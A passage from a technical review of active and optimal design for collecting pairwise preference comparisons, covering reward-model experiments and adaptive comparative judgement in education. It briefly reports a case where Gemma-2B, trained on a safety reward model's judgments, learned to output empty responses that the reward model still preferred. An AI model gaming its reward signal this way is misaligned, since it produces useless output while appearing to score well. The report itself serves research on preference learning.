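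The best pairs to compare can differ between these goals. Suppose there are three prompts, X, Y and Z, each with two responses and an unknown gap between their scores. The true gaps are 0.2, 1 and 3, and users send the prompts 5%, 90% and 5% of the time. The reference policy produces both responses equally often, and β = 1. The table gives the best division of 1,000 comparisons for each goal and the results, calculated from large-sample formulas.

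| Goal | X (gap 0.2) | Y (gap 1) | Z (gap 3) | Chance of misordering X | Policy shortfall (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate parameters (A-criterion) | 22% | 25% | 52% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Correct order of every pair (ρ\*) | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 10.7 |
| Good policy (Han and colleagues) | 19% | 73% | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |
| D-criterion | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3% | 1.5 |

The A-criterion again favours Z, the most lopsided pair. The ranking design assigns nearly all comparisons to X, the closest pair, while the policy design favours Y because users send it most often. The policy shortfall under the ranking design is about ten times that under the policy design, although the formulas are rough for the 23 comparisons that the ranking design assigns to Z.

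Ranking every pair correctly seems a poor goal for training a policy. If the gap between two responses is only 0.01, it takes about 160,000 comparisons to bring its standard error down to half the gap, and choosing the wrong response lowers the reward by just 0.01. The policy criterion avoids collecting so many comparisons for so little gain, but the developer must know which prompts users will send, which β will apply and roughly what the final policy will produce. A reward model that will be used to train several policies, or to rank responses for other purposes, has no single target of this kind. In this example the D-criterion is a reasonable compromise, because it is close to the best for parameters and policy, though it is not the best for any of the three goals.

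### From linear scores to neural networks

A common approximation is to calculate M from the current last layer, select pairs, and then retrain the whole network, including the features. The theorems do not apply to this procedure.

Retraining changes the feature differences of all the earlier comparisons. Suppose the old features describe accuracy and length, and retraining adds a feature for tone. Pairs that the experimenter chose for their differences in accuracy and length may hardly differ in tone. The experimenter can detect this gap by recomputing M with the new features. But the minimum eigenvalue condition applies to information that accumulates in one fixed parameter space, and past coverage may be lost each time the space changes.

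The retrained features also depend on the old answers. Training on yₖ adjusts zₖ to fit it, so the error εₖ no longer has mean zero given zₖ, and the martingale argument fails even for a fixed design. If the network has memorised its training answers, it also predicts probabilities near 0 or 1 for those pairs, so the weights p̂(1 − p̂) are close to zero even if raters are evenly split.

A neural network reward model also has no single true parameter to converge to. In a network with ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, we can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it, or swap two units in the same layer, without changing any score. At best, the predicted score differences can be consistent. The log-likelihood is also no longer jointly concave in the weights, so training may end at any of several maxima. The theory of Han and colleagues allows smooth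 nonlinear scores, but it assumes that the expected loss has a unique minimum, and its upper bound holds only above a sample size that grows with the number of parameters.

Even a truly linear last layer has too many features for the finite-sample bounds. With 4,096 features, the condition n ≥ 4dγ requires more than 7 billion comparisons.

The approximation is still reasonable to defend, because the linear theory applies exactly when the developer freezes the earlier layers and trains only the last one, provided that the frozen features can express the raters' preferences. *Towards Optimality* gives this reason for freezing its features, and adds that full retraining can distort pretrained features and make selection rules harder to compare. A developer can also learn the features from a first batch of answers and freeze them for later batches. The features then don't depend on the later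 answers, so the errors in those answers still have mean zero.

When the whole network changes, the approximation affects only which pairs raters see, because the final training uses the full network and the raters' real answers. A poor estimate of M wastes comparisons but does not make any answer wrong. Including some randomly chosen pairs limits the damage if the design neglects a direction. If pretraining has already produced good features and each batch changes them little, the recomputed M may be a good guide to the next batch. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models, so the case for them depends largely on experiments, including Shen and colleagues' tests of last-layer D-optimality.

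## Experiments with simulated raters

Shen and colleagues used simulated raters rather than people, as do most researchers who test these designs on reward models. They took the answers from a "golden" reward model, an existing reward model that stands in for the true preferences. Other researchers ask a large language model to read both responses and pick one.

### Why researchers simulate raters, and what this hides

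*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* gives practical reasons for using simulated raters. Its method generates new responses with the latest version of the model in every round, so no existing dataset contains preferences between them. A fair test also has to repeat the process for each dataset, model, selection rule and random seed, which would require far too many human judgments. In a test to choose the rater, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each judged 50 pairs of responses twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer both times for more than 90% of the pairs, and GPT-3.5 for only about 60%. If all the pairs were equally hard, 60% agreement would mean that GPT-3.5 chose its favoured response only 72% of the time.

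A consistent rater can still be unrealistic. A golden reward model gives every response a single score, so choosing the higher score never produces intransitive preferences like those in the 80/80/50 example. One answer also settles even the closest pair, whereas if people split 52% to 48%, it takes about 2,500 answers to reduce the standard error of the score gap to half the gap. Experimenters can restore the noise by drawing answers from the Bradley–Terry model, but then the raters follow the fitted model by construction. Neither kind of rater gets tired or changes standards during a session, so one assumption of the consistency theorems holds automatically.

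Simulated raters can also favor responses that no person would. In one experiment in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the language model Gemma-2B was trained on the judgments of Beaver-7B, a reward model designed for safety. The average length of Gemma-2B's responses fell from 206 characters to zero, and all 16 responses sampled after 500 steps were empty. Beaver-7B still preferred the trained model to the original more than 70% of the time.

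Replaying recorded human answers avoids some of these problems. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* does this in its main test, but its dataset has only one answer per pair, so repeating a question wouldn't show how much people disagree. Its 50 runs differ only in how it splits the data into training and test sets.

### Testing last-layer D-optimality

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of selecting pairs. Two used D-optimality, one with and one without the information from earlier comparisons. The others were entropy sampling, the largest predicted difference, the unweighted determinant, a batch version of BALD, a coreset method and random selection. A coreset is a small subset of the data that gives nearly the same fitted model as the whole pool.

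The experiments used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, with prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. The training data had ten responses to each of 40,000 prompts. The reward model was a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 units, which took an embedding of the prompt and response.

1. Draw 500 prompts at random. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so there are 22,500 possible comparisons within prompts.
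2. Sample about 20,000 of these as candidates.
3. Use the reward model from the previous round to select a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs.
4. Get the golden model's answers and retrain the whole network on all the data so far.

The experiments tested the reward models on 2,000 other prompts with 500 responses each. One measure was Spearman's rank correlation between the trained model's and the golden model's rankings of the responses to a prompt. The other was the golden model's score for the response that the trained model ranked first.

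Both D-optimal rules did better than the other methods on both measures, and their results varied less across the five random seeds. Shen and colleagues present the results as learning curves, which show how the methods rank but do not give a single figure for the labels saved. Using 1,000 prompts per round or 128 hidden units made little difference.

D-optimality could work without the earlier data because the last layer had only 64 features, few enough that even a batch of 125 could cover every direction. The method would work less well with the 4,096 features of a large language model's last layer.

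The D-optimal rules performed better with smaller batches, whereas the other rules showed no clear trend. One reason is that smaller batches let the experimenter update the estimated weights and features more often. With 10,000 labels in total, batches of 125 allow 80 updates and batches of 1,000 allow ten. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so frequent updates were practical. Selection was also stricter with smaller batches, because each round had about 20,000 candidates regardless of batch size, or 160 per label for the smallest batches and 20 for the largest. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of fresher estimates from that of having more pairs to choose from.

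### Comparing responses to different prompts

Shen and colleagues repeated the test, this time allowing pairs of responses to different prompts. The 5,000 responses in a round then form about 12.5 million pairs, and the rules again selected from 20,000 of them. In most cases all the methods learned faster, and the D-optimal rules still did best. Entropy sampling improved the most, probably because evenly matched responses to different prompts usually differ in many features. Evenly matched responses to the same prompt are often nearly the same, so comparing them gives little information.

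A golden reward model can easily compare responses to different prompts by comparing their scores, but a person might not know how to compare a good recipe with a good answer to a medical question. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach requires a single scale of quality across prompts. They argue that small changes in wording should leave responses comparable, but accept that what makes a good response may change sharply from one prompt to another.

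If the golden model was trained only on pairs that shared a prompt, as is usual, its training data did not determine how scores for different prompts compare. Some of its comparisons of responses to different prompts may therefore depend on arbitrary details of training, and asking people the same questions could give quite different results.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the last-layer method works because the embeddings are already close to linear features for predicting reward. The main limitation they mention is that noisy or uninformative embeddings could make the method less effective. They also leave open whether the embeddings that best capture human values differ from those that are best for generating text.

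### Personalising an image generator

Optimal design can also help a system learn one user's taste. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method builds a text prompt in six steps, starting with a subject and then adding words for things like style and lighting. At each step the rater picks the best of four images, so one episode gives six choices. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two options.

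The experiments test a fixed design, chosen before any answers are collected. It minimises a weighted version of the A-criterion, with the four options assumed equally likely to win. Schacht and colleagues also describe an adaptive version that updates the probabilities between batches, but they don't test it here, so the experiments compare a planned design with random exploration.

In the synthetic tests, the user's preferences were a vector computed from a sentence about warm colours and sunshine, medieval times or advanced technology. The vector came from CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space. The simulated choices followed the same linear model that the method fitted, with the same CLIP features, which makes the test favourable to the method. Over 25 runs with 10 to 110 episodes, the design recovered the preference vector more accurately than random exploration.

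In a harder test, GPT-4.1-mini acted as the rater. It received a description of one of ten styles and chose the image that matched it best. After 50 training episodes, or 300 choices, the designed method correctly predicted 60.4% of held-out choices on average, compared with 51.1% for random exploration and 25% for guessing. The advantage over random exploration was larger with fewer episodes, but the results varied widely between styles.

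| Style | Designed | Random | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk | 81.1% | 52.8% | +28.3 |
| Ancient | 71.7% | 48.9% | +22.8 |
| Minimalist | 53.9% | 45.6% | +8.3 |
| Noir | 47.2% | 51.7% | −4.4 |
| Landscape | 51.1% | 61.7% | −10.6 |
| Forest | 45.0% | 67.8% | −22.8 |

The design did better on seven of the ten styles. The standard error of the average difference, calculated from the variation between styles, is about 5.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from about −3 to 21 points and includes zero. Schacht and colleagues also tested the two methods on different questions, because they split each method's own 60 episodes into training and test sets. If the design shows more varied images, the answers to its test questions may be easier to predict. The synthetic tests avoid this problem by using separate test prompts.

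### A Bayesian rule for a small language model

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, combine an estimate of uncertainty with a search for good responses. They use a normal distribution to approximate the uncertainty about the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 parameters. Their method draws a set of plausible scores from this distribution and selects the response with the highest score. It then picks a rival using a weighted average of the rival's strength and the uncertainty about its chance of winning. The parameter α sets the balance, so that only strength counts at α = 1 and only uncertainty at α = 0.

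They tested the rule on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using dialogue prompts and the reward model PairRM as the rater. The baseline picked two responses to each prompt at random.

| Comparisons | Runs | Random pairs | Average over five values of α | Best value of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 56.1% | 59.0% | 59.7% (α = 0.5) |
| 3,500 | 1 | 54.9% | 60.8% | 63.5% (α = 1) |

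The figures are accuracy in predicting PairRM's answers on unseen prompts. All five settings did better than random selection at both budgets. But the gain of 8.6 points in the second row comes from a single run of the best of the five settings. Random selection did slightly worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, so the baseline results are probably quite noisy.

The study does not report how many queries the rule saves compared with random selection. For a different experiment, it reports that its method reached the same error 200 queries earlier than a Gaussian process method that also selected its queries actively. The task in that experiment was to find the minimum of the five-dimensional Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem for optimisation.

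### An early gain and a later null result

In 2024, *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* reported that active selection raised the average win rate of fine-tuned models by 1–6% compared with random selection. The models had about a billion parameters and were trained with DPO, with GPT-4 as the rater. The selection rule first kept the prompts for which the language model's responses varied most, then chose the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward.

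The paper argues that such pairs are valuable because the model learns a lot when it is confidently wrong. DPO weights the gradient from a pair by σ(−g) if the rater agrees with a predicted gap of g, and by σ(g) if the rater disagrees. For a gap of 3, these weights are 0.05 and 0.95. An even pair has a weight of 0.5 either way, so the lopsided pair has a higher average weight only if the model is wrong about it more than half the time. If the model's probabilities are correct, the lopsided pair's average weight is 0.09. The gradient also depends on how much the responses differ, but this calculation suggests the rule is most useful while the model's predictions are still poor.

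*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested the same kind of rule in 2026 and found no consistent benefit over random selection. The experiments used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, which generated new responses throughout training. The prompts tested harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The raters were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. Both methods had the same labelling budget, and every combination used three random seeds.

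The main measure was how often the rater preferred the trained model to its starting version. The experiments covered 27 combinations of prompts, rater and language model, which the table groups by rater.

| Rater | Combinations | Active rule ahead | Random ahead | Average difference in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 3 | 3 | 0 | +7.5 |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 2 | 7 | −4.5 |
| Skywork | 9 | 5 | 4 | +0.5 |
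| GPT-5 versions | 6 | 0 | 6 | −7.6 |

The paper concludes that active selection offers little or no benefit, but with the GPT-5 raters it did worse than random selection. Where the difference was largest, random selection reached a win rate of 85% and the active rule 66%, with standard deviations of about 1 point.

The paper also tracked accuracy on standard benchmarks to check whether the models lost general ability. Accuracy fell by more than 9 points on average in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, it fell by 10 and 12 points with two of the raters under random selection, but hardly fell under active selection. The paper suggests that active selection may prevent these drops in fragile models. However, given the large standard deviations, one failed run out of three probably produced most of the average drop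 in many of these cases, so the evidence comes from very few runs.

Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time is a serious drawback when the rater is a fast reward model, but it would matter much less if people were doing the labelling.

The only active rule the paper tested favours large predicted differences and does not use Fisher information. Shen and colleagues found that the largest-difference rule did worse than D-optimality. The null result is good evidence against the tested rule, but much weaker evidence against adaptive design in general. The paper suggests a broader explanation, that a modern model's responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn most of what it can from random pairs.

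### When uncertain pairs make poor training data

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared more rules on a larger scale in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each wrote a response, and the rule selected two of them. A large language model rated both responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average rating was labeled as preferred. Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model by DPO, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

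The table gives the improvement over that starting model, in percentage points. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences as noise if they are below 2 points for reward models or 0.8 points for fine-tuned models.

| Rule | What it selects | Reward model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain winning probability | 29.7 | 1.6 |
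| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that are both likely to be the best | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible difference in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen model, counting the large model's as the winner without asking a rater | 10.0 | 13.7 |

Of these rules, InfoMax is the closest to the information-based designs. Its lead over random selection was within the noise for reward models, and it was clearly worse than random selection for fine-tuning. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures. It is good at finding strong responses, but two strong responses differ too little to provide a clear training signal.

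DeltaUCB did much better. In fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 of its pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. This may still be consistent with the Fisher information formula. The formula gives lopsided pairs little weight, but it also contains the square of the feature difference, and two responses of very different quality probably differ in many features. In addition, DPO trains the model to produce the winning response as well as to recognise it, so a pair with an excellent winner can be useful even if the result was predictable.

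The advantage was not universal. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection did very well once the dataset was large. On prompts from Skywork, a dataset designed for training reward models, the original pairs produced a better reward model than any of the active rules.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Rater | Compared with | Budget | Result of active or designed selection |
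|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* | GPT-4 | Random pairs | Repeated batches | Win rate 1–6% higher on average |
| Shen and colleagues | Golden reward model | Random and five other rules | Batches of 125–1,000 | D-optimal rules best on both measures |
| Schacht and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | Random exploration | 300 choices | Accuracy 9.4 points higher on average, lower for three of ten styles |
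| Cercola and colleagues | PairRM | Random pairs | 1,400 comparisons | Accuracy 3.6 points higher at the best setting |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Reward models and GPT-5 | Random pairs | 625 training steps | Higher win rate in 10 of 27 combinations |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Large language model | Random pairs | About 60,000 comparisons | Reward model 1.9 points better with InfoMax, 6.1 with DeltaUCB |

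The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of the rules. DeltaQwen was the worst rule in Melikidze and colleagues' reward-model test and the best in their fine-tuning test, although both tests used the same pairs. Shen and colleagues measured only how well a reward model ranks responses, which is close to what D-optimality aims for. *Random Is Hard to Beat* measured the final policy, which also depends on how training changes the model's responses, so a rule can improve the reward model without improving the policy.

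The candidate pool limits what any selection rule can achieve. Suppose the usefulness of the candidate pairs is roughly normally distributed. If its standard deviation is 10% of the average, the best of 100 candidates is only about 25% more useful than a random one. If it is 40%, the best is about twice as useful. Responses from 30 different models probably vary much more than several responses from one model. A pool drawn from many models can also contain better responses than the model in training would write. This may explain why selecting large differences worked for Melikidze and colleagues but not in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

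Rules also need to avoid asking similar questions repeatedly. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, say that earlier Bayesian methods had not met expectations in preference modelling. They added a term that favours varied prompts and reported needing 33–68% fewer labels on two human preference datasets. The D-criterion has a similar effect because it gives less credit to pairs that repeat existing information. A synthetic test in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* used 60 easy pairs that varied in many directions and 40 close pairs that shared one additional direction. Entropy sampling, which does not account for this repetition, concentrated on the close pairs, learned little about the other directions and did much worse than every other method.

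Feature quality matters because the selection rules compute similarity and uncertainty from the features. Shen and colleagues used informative embeddings and a last layer small enough to estimate from a few hundred answers. A model with poorer features may treat two very different pairs as equivalent, or be uncertain about differences that raters do not care about. *ActiveDPO* (2025) found that different language models need different training pairs to perform well. The paper also predicts that active methods will perform similarly on very noisy datasets. If so, a test with a nearly noise-free rater could exaggerate the difference between a good rule and random selection.

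## Studies with human judges

Most of the evidence on how people answer adaptively chosen comparisons comes from education. In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners choose the better of two pieces of students' work, and the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores. In adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ), software pairs pieces of similar estimated quality. Adaptive pairing can inflate the usual measure of reliability. Before researchers found this, ACJ seemed to give very reliable results from few comparisons.

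### Adaptive comparative judgement

A research project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed ACJ between 2004 and 2010. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the main trial. Pupils in 17 schools produced 357 digital portfolios of design work, and 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The software worked in rounds and included every portfolio in at least one comparison per round.

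1. In the first round, pair the portfolios at random and give each winner a point.
2. In the next three rounds, pair portfolios that have the same number of points, as in a Swiss chess tournament.
3. Fit a score to each portfolio.
4. From then on, pair portfolios whose estimated scores differ by about 0.67, so that the better one should win two times in three, and refit after each round.

A pair with two-to-one odds gives 89% as much information as an even pair, and the judges found the task of telling such pairs apart acceptable. The trial stopped after 17 rounds.

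The software reports a statistic called scale separation reliability:

SSR = 1 − E²/S²,

where S is the standard deviation of the estimated scores and E² is the average squared standard error. The variance S² contains both real differences and estimation error, so the SSR is meant to be the share of the variance that is real. In the school trial, S was almost 3 and E was about 0.67, which gives an SSR of 0.95.

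*Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported an even higher SSR of 0.97, after 23 judges made 3,519 comparisons of 564 geography essays, about 12 per essay. Different examiners' marks on a similar question had correlated at only 0.59. A meta-analysis cited in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer) found that comparative judgement in general takes about 37 comparisons per piece of work to reach an SSR of 0.90.

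The geography scores had a standard deviation of 4.96. Under the model, an essay one standard deviation above average would beat an average essay 99.3% of the time, which seems implausible for essays that examiners find hard to mark consistently. If the true standard deviation were 2 and E stayed at 0.81, the SSR would be 0.86. Anything that spreads the scores out without increasing E raises the reported reliability.

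### How coin flips can look reliable

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

Suppose 100 essays are equally good and the judges choose by flipping coins. The first round pairs the essays at random, so 50 win and 50 lose. For the next nine rounds, the software pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers. The two groups therefore meet only in the first round, where the winners won all 50 comparisons by definition. Ford's condition fails, so the maximum likelihood estimate puts the groups infinitely far apart. A common correction treats the record as 50.5 wins to 0.5, which gives a gap of log 101, or about 4.6.

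This gap alone adds about 2.3² = 5.3 to the variance of the scores. Chance differences within each group add about 0.5, and E² is about 0.44. The SSR is therefore about 1 − 0.44/5.8 = 0.92, even though the essays do not differ. If the software had paired all the essays at random in every round, the first-round losers would have won about half of their later comparisons with the winners. The gap would have nearly disappeared, and the SSR would have been close to zero.

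Real ACJ is less extreme because a first-round loser that wins its next comparisons soon meets first-round winners. But the software still uses early results to choose pairs, so it rarely compares essays that those results placed far apart. Verhavert and colleagues quote an apt description of this kind of adaptivity, that it "capitalizes on chance".

The example is compatible with the consistency theorems because, without further comparisons between the groups, information about the gap stops growing and the minimum eigenvalue condition fails. The greedy information rule would eventually compare the groups again. But at an estimated gap of 4.6, the weight p(1 − p) is only 0.01, so by the D-score formula the rule would not choose a pair from different groups until each essay had taken part in nearly 100 comparisons. ACJ sessions usually stop after 12 to 20 comparisons per essay. An estimator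 can therefore be consistent and still exaggerate the differences after as many comparisons as an experimenter can realistically collect.

Verhavert and colleagues note that inflation may matter little to someone who needs only a ranking, because stretching a scale does not change the order. It matters more when decisions depend on the scores themselves. In a preference model, a stretched scale makes the predicted probabilities too extreme.

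### Checking against separate comparisons

Experimenters can measure the inflation by collecting comparisons that the adaptive rule did not choose. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, did this with school English essays. They ran an adaptive session and a non-adaptive one, and had judges compare every pair of essays in a subset.

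| Measure | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Adaptive session, as reported by the SSR | 0.97 |
| Adaptive session, after correction using the complete set of comparisons | 0.82 |
| Non-adaptive session | 0.70 |

Their final analysis changed the last two figures only slightly, to 0.84 and 0.72. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates reliability to the amount of data, raising reliability from 0.70 to 0.97 would take about 14 times as many random comparisons, while raising it to 0.82 would take about twice as many. So adaptive pairing may have improved reliability, but by much less than the SSR suggested. Even this gain is uncertain, because the non-adaptive scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

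Another check is to have two teams of judges assess the same work in separate sessions. Kimbell reports that the software company Digital Assess tried this with essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. The SSR was 0.95, but the two teams' scores correlated at only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics work, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, with an SSR of around 0.9. Inflation may not fully explain the gap for the essays, since the two teams may have valued different qualities.

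Splitting the judges of one adaptive session into two halves and correlating the results is not enough. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, list split-halves reliability and the SSR as the two widely used measures. In the coin-flip example, however, the software used everyone's first-round answers to choose all the later pairs, so both halves would contain the same separation into winners and losers and would agree about differences that do not exist. Running two separate sessions, each with its own pairing, would avoid this problem.

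### Remedies and their cost

The developers accepted that the original algorithm could inflate the SSR, but argued that adaptive pairing was still worthwhile. Kimbell describes simulations by Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who worked on the software, in which the inflation was worst in early rounds and when judges discriminated poorly between pieces of work. When judges discriminated well, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 between the estimated scores of paired pieces, and not trusting the SSR before round 15 with a gap of 1.5 or round 12 with a gap of 2.5. Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 was sensible but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using with that gap.

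The answer depends on the true spread of quality. The table gives the average weight p(1 − p) as a percentage of its value for an evenly matched pair, assuming normally distributed scores and accurate estimates of the gaps between them. Bramley considered a standard deviation of 1.9 realistic, while the developers associated 6.6 with expert judges.

| Pairing | True standard deviation 1.9 | True standard deviation 6.6 |
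|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 17% |
| Gap of 0.67 | 89% | 89% |
| Gap of 1.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Gap of 2.5 | 28% | 28% |

With the smaller standard deviation, a gap of 1.5 gives only about 20% more information than random pairing, and a gap of 2.5 gives less than random pairing. With the larger one, 6.6, even a gap of 2.5 gives more. But a standard deviation of 6.6 would mean that an essay one standard deviation above average loses to an average one about once in 700 comparisons. An estimate that large from an adaptive session could be inflated. Bramley's doubt therefore seems justified for ordinary essays.

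Adding random comparisons helps, but a few are not enough. In the coin-flip example, suppose the software chose one in ten of the later pairs at random. About 23 of these would pair essays from different groups, and each group would win about half of them. The estimated gap would fall from 4.6 to 1.7 and the SSR from 0.92 to about 0.6, which is still far too high because the first-round results remain in the data. A longer random opening has a similar effect. If the software ran five random rounds before sorting the essays into a better and a worse half, the gap would be about 1.6.

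Another remedy is to compare new work only with a reference set whose scores are already fixed, so that chance results cannot stretch the scale. Verhavert and colleagues tested this with economics essays. Fifteen examiners first scored 160 essays using non-adaptive pairing, with about 30 comparisons per essay. The experimenters then removed 20 essays, and ten of the examiners compared each of these with ten adaptively chosen essays from the remaining 140. With the full reference scores, the standard deviation of the 20 new scores was within about 0.1 of its original value of 2.15. With reference scores based on eight comparisons per essay, it was about 1 higher than the original. The reference scores therefore have to be accurate, and most of the work goes into producing them.

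Experimenters can also correct the estimates afterwards. The most common penalty in comparative judgement adds ε(1 − 2w/m) to the wins of a piece that won w of its m comparisons, usually with ε = 0.3. With random pairing, a top essay might win 19 of 20 comparisons, and the penalty would subtract 0.27 wins. With Swiss pairing, the same essay meets stronger opponents and might win only 14, so the penalty would subtract only 0.12, even though the scale needs more correction under Swiss pairing.

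Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, compared this penalty with three others by simulating 100 items over 20 rounds. All four greatly reduced the bias with random pairing. With Swiss pairing, the only effective penalty was the one that uses an item's estimated chance of beating all the other items instead of its record against the opponents it met. They also proposed a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias from simulated data and removes most of it for both kinds of pairing.

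Some users may have moved away from adaptive methods before these corrections were available. Hamilton and Tawn report that concern about inflated reliability led Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive and No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme.

### Adaptive polling with online workers

When the true scores are known, experimenters can test accuracy without relying on a reliability statistic. In *Adaptive Polling for Information Aggregation* (2012), Pfeiffer, Gao and colleagues used 12 pictures, each with between 318 and 469 dots. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, which of two pictures had more dots. Each worker answered one question and earned 5 cents, plus another 5 cents if the answer was correct.

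Pfeiffer and colleagues ran six trials with an adaptive method and six with random pairs, each with 100 workers. The adaptive method fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model after each answer and represented its uncertainty by a normal distribution. It then chose the pair whose answer was expected to change that distribution most, as measured by KL divergence.

The adaptive trials reduced the entropy of the estimated distribution faster (p = 0.01). This result alone would not be convincing, because entropy, like the SSR, depends on the model's estimate of its precision. But the adaptive estimates also gave higher probability density to the scores calculated from the real dot counts (p = 0.016). Despite the small number of trials and the wide variation between them, this is good evidence that adaptive pairing made the estimates more accurate.

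In one adaptive trial, the final ranking had only two errors, both between neighbouring pictures. The pictures in one of these pairs had 381 and 383 dots, and under the model a worker has a 51% chance of comparing them correctly.

Workers answered fewer questions correctly in the adaptive trials than in the random ones (p = 0.005), because the adaptive rule chose harder pairs. This reduced bonus payments by about 10%, a saving that would not have occurred with a fixed payment per answer.

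The experiment was favourable to the model in two ways. Every worker judged the same objective quantity, whereas people can disagree about which response they prefer. Since nobody answered more than one question, no worker could tire or change standards during the trial. The workers were biased towards the picture on the right, choosing it about 60% of the time when the numbers of dots were nearly equal. The experimenters placed the pictures at random, so the bias did not favour any particular picture.

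### Reward learning from live raters

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early experiment on reward models, also chose its comparisons adaptively. It trained several reward models on comparisons of short video clips and requested labels for the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In the main experiments, people compared clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Another test compared this selection rule with random selection on the same kinds of task, using synthetic labels computed from each task's known reward. The rule made performance worse on some tasks. Because the labels were synthetic, the test does not show how the two methods compare when people judge the clips.

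The newer reward-model experiments described earlier do not settle this question either, because they used simulated raters or archived human answers. Archived answers contain real human noise, but the people who gave them were not judging a series of pairs chosen by the rule under test. If a rule gives raters one difficult pair after another, their answers may get worse, and archived answers would not show this effect.

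### Information per hour

Fisher information measures how much an experimenter learns from each answer, but employers usually pay raters for their time. An even pair has a weight of 0.25, and a pair with a gap of 1.5 has 0.15. If the even pair takes more than 1.7 times as long to judge, the uneven pair gives more information per hour.

Guessing has a similar effect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters split evenly between two equally good items, but their answers would still respond to a small difference in quality. If a rater guesses at random a fraction g of the time, the information from an evenly matched pair falls to 0.25(1 − g)². With g = 0.2 it is 0.16, about the same as from a careful answer to a pair with a quality gap of 1.5.

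The human studies suggest that these drawbacks could matter, but they do not measure them for close pairs. In Whitehouse and Pollitt's study, the median comparison took 133 seconds, and individual judges' medians ranged from 53 to 492 seconds. Slower judges tended to disagree more with the others (correlation 0.60). These figures compare judges rather than pairs, so they do not show whether close pairs took longer.

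Verhavert and colleagues found that, as the reference set became more accurate, the number of comparisons needed to reach a reliability of 0.70 rose from 76 to 105. They suggest that closer pairs or tiredness may have led the examiners to make more errors. A simpler explanation is that their reliability target depends on the spread of the reference scores, which was smaller in the more accurate set (a standard deviation of 2.13 instead of 2.75). The same target therefore required a squared standard error 40% smaller, which takes more comparisons even if the examiners make no extra errors.

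*Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026) describes the strain on judges more directly. Nine examiners each made 90 adaptive comparisons of papers from one of two law courses, 107 papers in all. Several called the work "mechanical" or "mentally tiring", and examiners disliked having to choose between papers with different but comparable strengths.

| Course | Length of papers | Written reason required | Examiners' median times per comparison | SSR |
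|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate law | 1,000–3,000 words | No | About 1.5 minutes or less for four examiners, 12 minutes for one | 0.89 |
| Tax law | Usually 3,500–4,000 words | Yes | 2, 8.5, 12 and 22 minutes | 0.85 |

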